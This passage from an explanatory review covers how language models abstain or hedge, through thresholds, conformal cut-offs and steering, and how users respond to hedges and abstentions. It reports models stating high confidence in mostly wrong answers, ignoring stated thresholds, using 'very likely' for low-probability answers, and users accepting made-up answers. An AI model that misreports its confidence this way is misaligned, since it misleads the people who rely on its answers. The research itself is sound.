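| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models would have scored 0.31 to 0.69 higher by following their own stated confidence, but their scores would still have been below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. The loss in the third column can mislead because it is calculated as if the stated confidence were accurate. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the smallest loss but the lowest actual score in the table, because it stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

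The prompt may have contributed to the result, since it also told the models to provide their "best answer". A second version that told them to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference. Neither version stated the threshold, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the prompt told four models to silently rate their confidence in their answer and abstain if it was below T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The models abstained more as T rose, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so the most likely one had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the instruction would never have abstained at that threshold.

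The prompt's wording also affected how often the model abstained. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found a larger effect of wording in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, though abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Even when the prompt told the models how likely their answer was to be right, their decisions barely depended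 on the threshold. A jump in abstention after an instruction therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the number it was given. Kalai and colleagues found more abstention at higher stated thresholds in leading models, so larger models may follow such instructions better.

### A cut-off outside the model

Separate software can apply a threshold exactly if it has a confidence score for each answer. The model always answers, and the software replaces any answer that scores below the threshold with "I don't know". An operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining the model.

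Before setting a threshold, operators usually need to correct the model's confidence score using questions with known answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* did this for P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. Across the 12 small models, a threshold of 50% released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75%, 17% were released and 82% of those were right, and at 90%, 4% were released and 89% of those were right. The correction needs enough labelled questions to work. For one model at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than always abstaining when fitted to 100 questions, and better when fitted to 200.

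A cut-off can only select from the answers a model gives, so TAPS, the method in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), improves the answers first. It uses reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, so abstaining earns no reward. A separate confidence score then determines which answers to release. The most reliable score came from a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was right.

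TAPS was compared with models trained to abstain, with the cut-off set so that both answered the same share of questions. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, TAPS with the probe had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. That advantage came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TAPS was 0.3 points worse on the other two. TAPS is therefore about as good as TruthRL, and its cut-off can be adjusted when the model is used.

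The comparison also suggests that training a model to abstain does little to improve its choice of when to abstain. The untrained model would have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was almost the same, 84.6%, for a cut-off based on agreement among ten samples. TruthRL's remaining advantage over a simple cut-off came from giving better answers.

TAPS allows very fine adjustment of the threshold, because the software can rank all the answers by confidence and release as many as the operator wants. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. An operator could add a cut-off to a TruthRL model, but only to make it answer less, because the model produces no answer when it abstains.

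The next table shows how many right answers are lost at different settings. It gives results per 100 TriviaQA questions for Qwen3-8B with TAPS and the probe, calculated from the coverage and error rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 78.1 | 67.0 | 11.1 |
| 60.2 | 56.7 | 3.5 |
| 46.0 | 44.6 | 1.4 |

At the first setting, TruthRL gave 66.1 right answers and 12.1 wrong ones. Moving to the second setting avoids 7.6 errors but loses 10.4 right answers, which is worthwhile if one error outweighs more than about 1.4 right answers. Moving to the third avoids only two more errors and loses another 12 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if one error outweighs more than about six.

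A stricter cut-off doesn't always make the answers reliable. On the obscure questions in PopQA, when TAPS released only the highest-confidence 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 25% of those were still wrong.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

An operator who wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong needs to know which cut-off achieves that. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out questions to choose cut-offs with a statistical guarantee.

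Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, first use it to guarantee how often a model answers. Suppose a developer has the model answer nine held-out questions and gives each answer an uncertainty score. For the model to answer 80% of new questions, the developer sets the cut-off at the eighth lowest score, and the model abstains on anything above it. If a new question comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the model answers. In general, for the model to answer a share 1−α of new questions, the cut-off from n held-out questions is the score with rank (1−α)(n+1), rounded up.

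This guarantees coverage, and it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. To limit errors, the developer also has to mark the held-out answers as right or wrong. A 2024 method by Yadkori and colleagues limits the share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly. A model that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong meets a 5% limit, although half its answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a minimum for the share of released answers that are right. That share averaged 75% in their tests on six datasets, but this level isn't guaranteed.

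Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among released answers directly. For each possible cut-off, they count the n held-out answers it would release and the W wrong ones among them. The observed error rate W/n may be low through luck, so they add a margin to get an upper bound:

$$\frac{W}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

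K is the number of cut-offs considered, and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The chosen cut-off is the one that releases the most answers while keeping the bound within the target.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out questions and three possible cut-offs, and wants to be 95% sure that at most 10% of released answers are wrong.

| Cut-off on confidence | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
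|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 64 | 8.0% | 13.1% |

The developer should choose 0.8. The cut-off of 0.7 had an observed error rate below 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be higher.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models, using disagreement in meaning among ten sampled answers as the uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of all questions wrong. With a target error rate of 10% and a tighter version of the bound, it answered 83% of the questions and got 9.1% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 39% and got 3.7% of those wrong. Vicuna 7B, an older model, got 41% of a set of common-sense questions wrong, and no cut-off met the 5% target in any of 100 random splits of the data. In such cases, the method flags the target as unattainable.

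The proof requires the developer to fix the candidate cut-offs in advance and include their number, K, in the margin. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a cut-off and left K out of the margin, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results. For Vicuna 13B, the method found a cut-off for the 5% target in 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%.

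Any such guarantee also depends on how the developer grades the answers. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model and dataset with the same kind of score, but used a language model to judge the answers. When the tested model answered 73% of the questions, they found 22% of its answers wrong. The two studies' prompts may have differed too, but the grading probably explains much of the gap between their results.

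The conformal guarantee depends above all on new questions resembling the held-out ones. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows the effect of a mismatch, although its cut-off had no such guarantee. It corrected models' confidence scores on TriviaQA and then applied a 75% threshold to the more obscure questions in PopQA, where the models scored worse than if they had always abstained. Swapping the two datasets made the cut-off too cautious. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-off on held-out questions, but claims no conformal guarantee because new questions may differ from them. Even when the questions match, the guarantee covers only the average error rate, so a medical chatbot with 5% errors overall could still be wrong on 20% of questions about doses.

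### A control inside the model

A developer with access to a model's activations can make it more or less willing to answer by steering it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes doing this with Gemma 3 27B, using a direction that separated 25 answers the model was sure of from 25 it was less sure of.

Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Between these two settings, right answers per 100 questions rose from about 20 to 50, and wrong answers from 14 to 43. About half of the extra answers were right, compared with 59% of the answers at the low-confidence setting. Steering therefore strongly controlled how many questions Gemma answered, but Gemma was not very good at choosing which ones to answer.

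Steering also doesn't let an operator directly set a confidence threshold, such as 80%. About two thirds of its effect came from shifting probability between the answers and the option to abstain, and only about a quarter from changing how the model turned confidence into a decision. An operator would have to test different steering strengths to find one that produces an acceptable error rate.

Another approach is to train the model to follow a threshold in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tried this with OLMo 3 7B, training it on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both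 versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. The first training method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, even at a threshold it had not seen in training.

### What each method needs

| Method | Requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | None | The model may ignore the number, and wording can matter more |
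| Cut-off on stated confidence | A stated number for each answer | Overconfident errors get through |
| Cut-off on agreement between samples | About ten extra samples per question | It is slow, and misses errors the model repeats |
| Cut-off on corrected probabilities | Token probabilities and labelled questions | The correction may not suit new kinds of question |
| Cut-off on a probe | Activations and labelled answers | The developer must refit the probe whenever the model changes |
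| Steering | Activations and some example questions | It doesn't set a precise threshold |
| Training on stated thresholds | Thousands of labelled questions and retraining | Small changes to the prompt can override it |

To guarantee an error rate, a developer also needs a separate set of labelled questions, whichever confidence score the cut-off uses.

Someone using a commercial chatbot can usually adjust the threshold only by writing instructions. A company building on a commercial model can also sample several answers to the same question or prompt the model to state its confidence, but it often can't get token probabilities or activations. If the company is building a tool that answers only questions about drug doses, it could collect typical questions, have pharmacists mark the model's answers, and use the results to set a strict cut-off.

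## How do people respond to hedges and to "I don't know"?

The value of hedging and abstaining depends on what people do next. When a chatbot withholds a doubtful answer about a drug dose, the user may call a pharmacist, guess, or try another chatbot. If it gives a hedged answer instead, the user may check it, ignore the hedge, or discard an answer that was right.

Experiments on hedges and abstentions measure trust (what people think of the system), reliance (whether they act on its answer) and whether their final decision is correct. These measures can move in different directions, because people who trust an unreliable system less may make better decisions. In the experiments below, hedges improved decisions when people could look the answer up elsewhere, and people liked abstentions less than wrong answers.

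### Hedges in answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw only AI answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. All four groups could search the web.

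| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

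First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system and less likely to agree with it, but people's final answers were correct more often. Nearly all of the improvement came on questions the system got wrong. The differences between impersonal hedges and plain answers could be due to chance. It was reasonable for people to be less willing to use the system, since it did no better than a coin toss and people who worked without it did at least as well as any other group.

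Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. It only prompted people to be more careful. In the first-person group, hedging a wrong answer raised the share of correct decisions from 43.6% to 52.0%, while hedging a right answer lowered it from about 93% to 89%. If the AI's answer has probability p of being right, the hedge therefore changes the share of correct decisions by about

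$$8.4\,(1-p) - 3.7\,p$$

percentage points. This is positive only if p is below about 0.69. For impersonal hedges, the gain on wrong answers was 15.2 points and the loss on right ones was 11.7, which puts the limit at about 0.57. Above these limits, a hedge leads people to discard more right answers than wrong ones. The estimates are rough, and they treat all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, hedging is worthwhile at higher probabilities too.

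First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful about answers without a hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group gave the correct answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge and 32.8% in the impersonal group. People may take "I'm not sure" to be about the system and "it's not clear" to be about the question. When asked why the system had expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. That would also explain why only first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system.

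### When readers cannot check the answer

A reader who recognises that an answer is doubtful still needs a better one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested 301 people who had little to go on besides the AI's reply. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all well behind current models. Participants read each answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

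The models' confidence, computed from their token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right.

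The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and analysed the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

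Hedges probably improved decisions in Kim and colleagues' study because participants could search the web. Someone with no other source of information may do best to accept even a doubtful answer. Including sources with an answer can also help. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that they relied less on wrong ones when the reply included sources.

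### How people learn what a hedge means

In 2023, *Relying on the Unreliable* tested how people react to phrases that GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models commonly used. In a game about the capitals of little-known countries, 25 people saw only the start of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the phrase was confident and nearly 90% of the time when it was a plain statement. When the phrase expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So if a model leaves out a needed hedge, most readers will think it is sure.

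Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When the AI was confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.

For the second group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the AI's wording was accurate again. For the third group, the AI hedged five right answers instead. Participants chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds, because they rejected many right answers, but in 98% of the later ones. Confident errors did more lasting damage to people's judgement than needless hedges. The size of the difference is uncertain because the groups were small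 and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. The game also measured only reliance and correct choices, not whether people would want to keep using the AI.

### Words and numbers

People in the game agreed about clear expressions of certainty or doubt, but differed widely over phrases in between. Given such a phrase, some relied on the answer and others looked it up.

Researchers measure such differences directly by asking for numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), people and models read that someone believes a statement is, say, "likely" to be true, then estimate the probability that person has in mind. Models largely agree on how to rank such phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 phrases to 19 models, and all of them ranked the phrases in the same order.

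Models don't necessarily use phrases like "I think" and "very likely" in their usual order of confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists an average probability for each phrase GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. The average was 0.71 for "I think" but only 0.355 for "very likely", so a reader who took these phrases in their usual sense would trust the wrong answers. Some averages were exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that GPT-4o used those phrases only a few times, so the individual figures may be unreliable.

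A percentage would remove the ambiguity, but numbers don't necessarily improve decisions, and OpenAI told models in its October 2025 rules not to give a percentage unless asked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the medical experiment and ran it with 192 people, using answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or shading that showed the uncertainty of each word.

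None of the three displays significantly changed how confident people were in the AI's answers or how often their own answers were correct. The share of correct answers was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4%). The diagram made people less likely to check the AI's answers by clicking on a link. They did so for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, perhaps because the diagram made checking seem unnecessary.

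Villavicencio and colleagues point out that such uncertainty scores often show high confidence in wrong answers, so displaying them would have reassured people about answers they should have doubted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that words work better than numbers. A fair comparison would show one group "I think" and another "70% sure" for the same answers, based on the same estimate of confidence.

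### What happens if every answer has a hedge

A hedge on every answer, like Kim and colleagues' random hedges, doesn't show readers which answers to check. The random hedges helped only because half the AI's answers were wrong. If a system were right 95% of the time and put a first-person hedge on every answer, then by the estimates above, the hedges would correct about 0.4 decisions in every 100 and change about 3.5 from right to wrong.

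Even that assumes people keep paying attention to the hedges. Kim and colleagues' participants saw only four hedges in a single session. Someone who sees "I think" in every reply for months will probably stop noticing it. People already seem to ignore the standard warnings that chatbots can make mistakes, since Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept wrong answers despite them.

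### Satisfaction with abstentions

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States rated replies to 18 general questions. The researchers had instructed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write both correct and false answers. For some groups, two or four of the 18 replies were "I'm unable to answer that question", alone or with a reason.

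Participants' average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 was roughly 3.8 for right answers, 3.0 for wrong answers and 1.4 for abstentions, judging by the reported differences. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they preferred an answer they partly doubted to no answer. A model chosen or trained to maximise these ratings would never abstain. The raters who mark down hedges in training data create a similar incentive.

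Giving a reason helped when the AI rarely abstained. When it abstained in two of 18 replies, explaining that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained in four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Without a reason, "I'm unable to answer that question" could sound like a policy refusal, which may be part of why people disliked it so much.

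People disliked individual abstentions but generally didn't rate the system lower overall because of them. A combined rating of its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and people's intention to use it again was about the same whether the system never abstained or abstained on four of 18 questions. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher.

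Abstaining also didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgement. In this experiment, though, caution didn't reflect good judgement, because the abstentions replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers and left half the remaining answers wrong in every group. People might come to value abstentions if they could see that abstaining made the other answers more reliable. The participants also never had to act on an answer and never learned which ones were false, so their ratings don't reflect most of the harm that errors do.

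### Do users leave a model that abstains?

There is little public evidence on what people do after getting "I don't know" from a real product. The closest comes from *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), which uses public logs of conversations with 15 models. Because a model's replies vary, it may answer a prompt from one user and refuse a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, adjusting for the content of the prompt.

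Kireyev could measure the effect of refusals precisely for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

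These results may not apply to abstention, because Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation system had scored as potentially harmful, so most of the refusals were probably on grounds of harm. Ending a conversation is also different from leaving a product, since someone who gets "I don't know" may look elsewhere and return the next day. Continuing a conversation doesn't show satisfaction either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation logs show what users say next but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

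Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot. Among users who eventually gave up on the chatbot, about 45% did so after a single failure to make progress, a figure that excludes users who never gave up. The finding suggests that unhelpful replies can drive people away, but a bank's customers usually want to complete a task, and the chatbot may have failed by misunderstanding them rather than by abstaining.

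The commercial worry is reasonable, because an abstention disappoints users immediately, while they may not notice a confident error for weeks, or ever. A company that tracks ratings and conversation length will see most of what it loses by abstaining but little of the harm its errors do. That harm can be considerable. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which users accepted an AI's made-up answers to unanswerable questions more than half the time.

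The evidence does not show that occasional abstention drives users away. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, abstaining on up to 22% of questions did not change the system's overall rating, although the session was short and participants had no other chatbot to switch to. A model that abstained on half of everyday questions might well lose users. For a drug-dose tool, even losing users could be acceptable, because some of the people who kept using a tool that abstained less would act on wrong doses.

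Companies could study this with data they already have. Kireyev's method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations and could also measure responses to hedging. To compare abstentions with errors fairly, a company would need to follow users for longer and record whether they return after an "I don't know" and whether they return after discovering that a confident answer was wrong.
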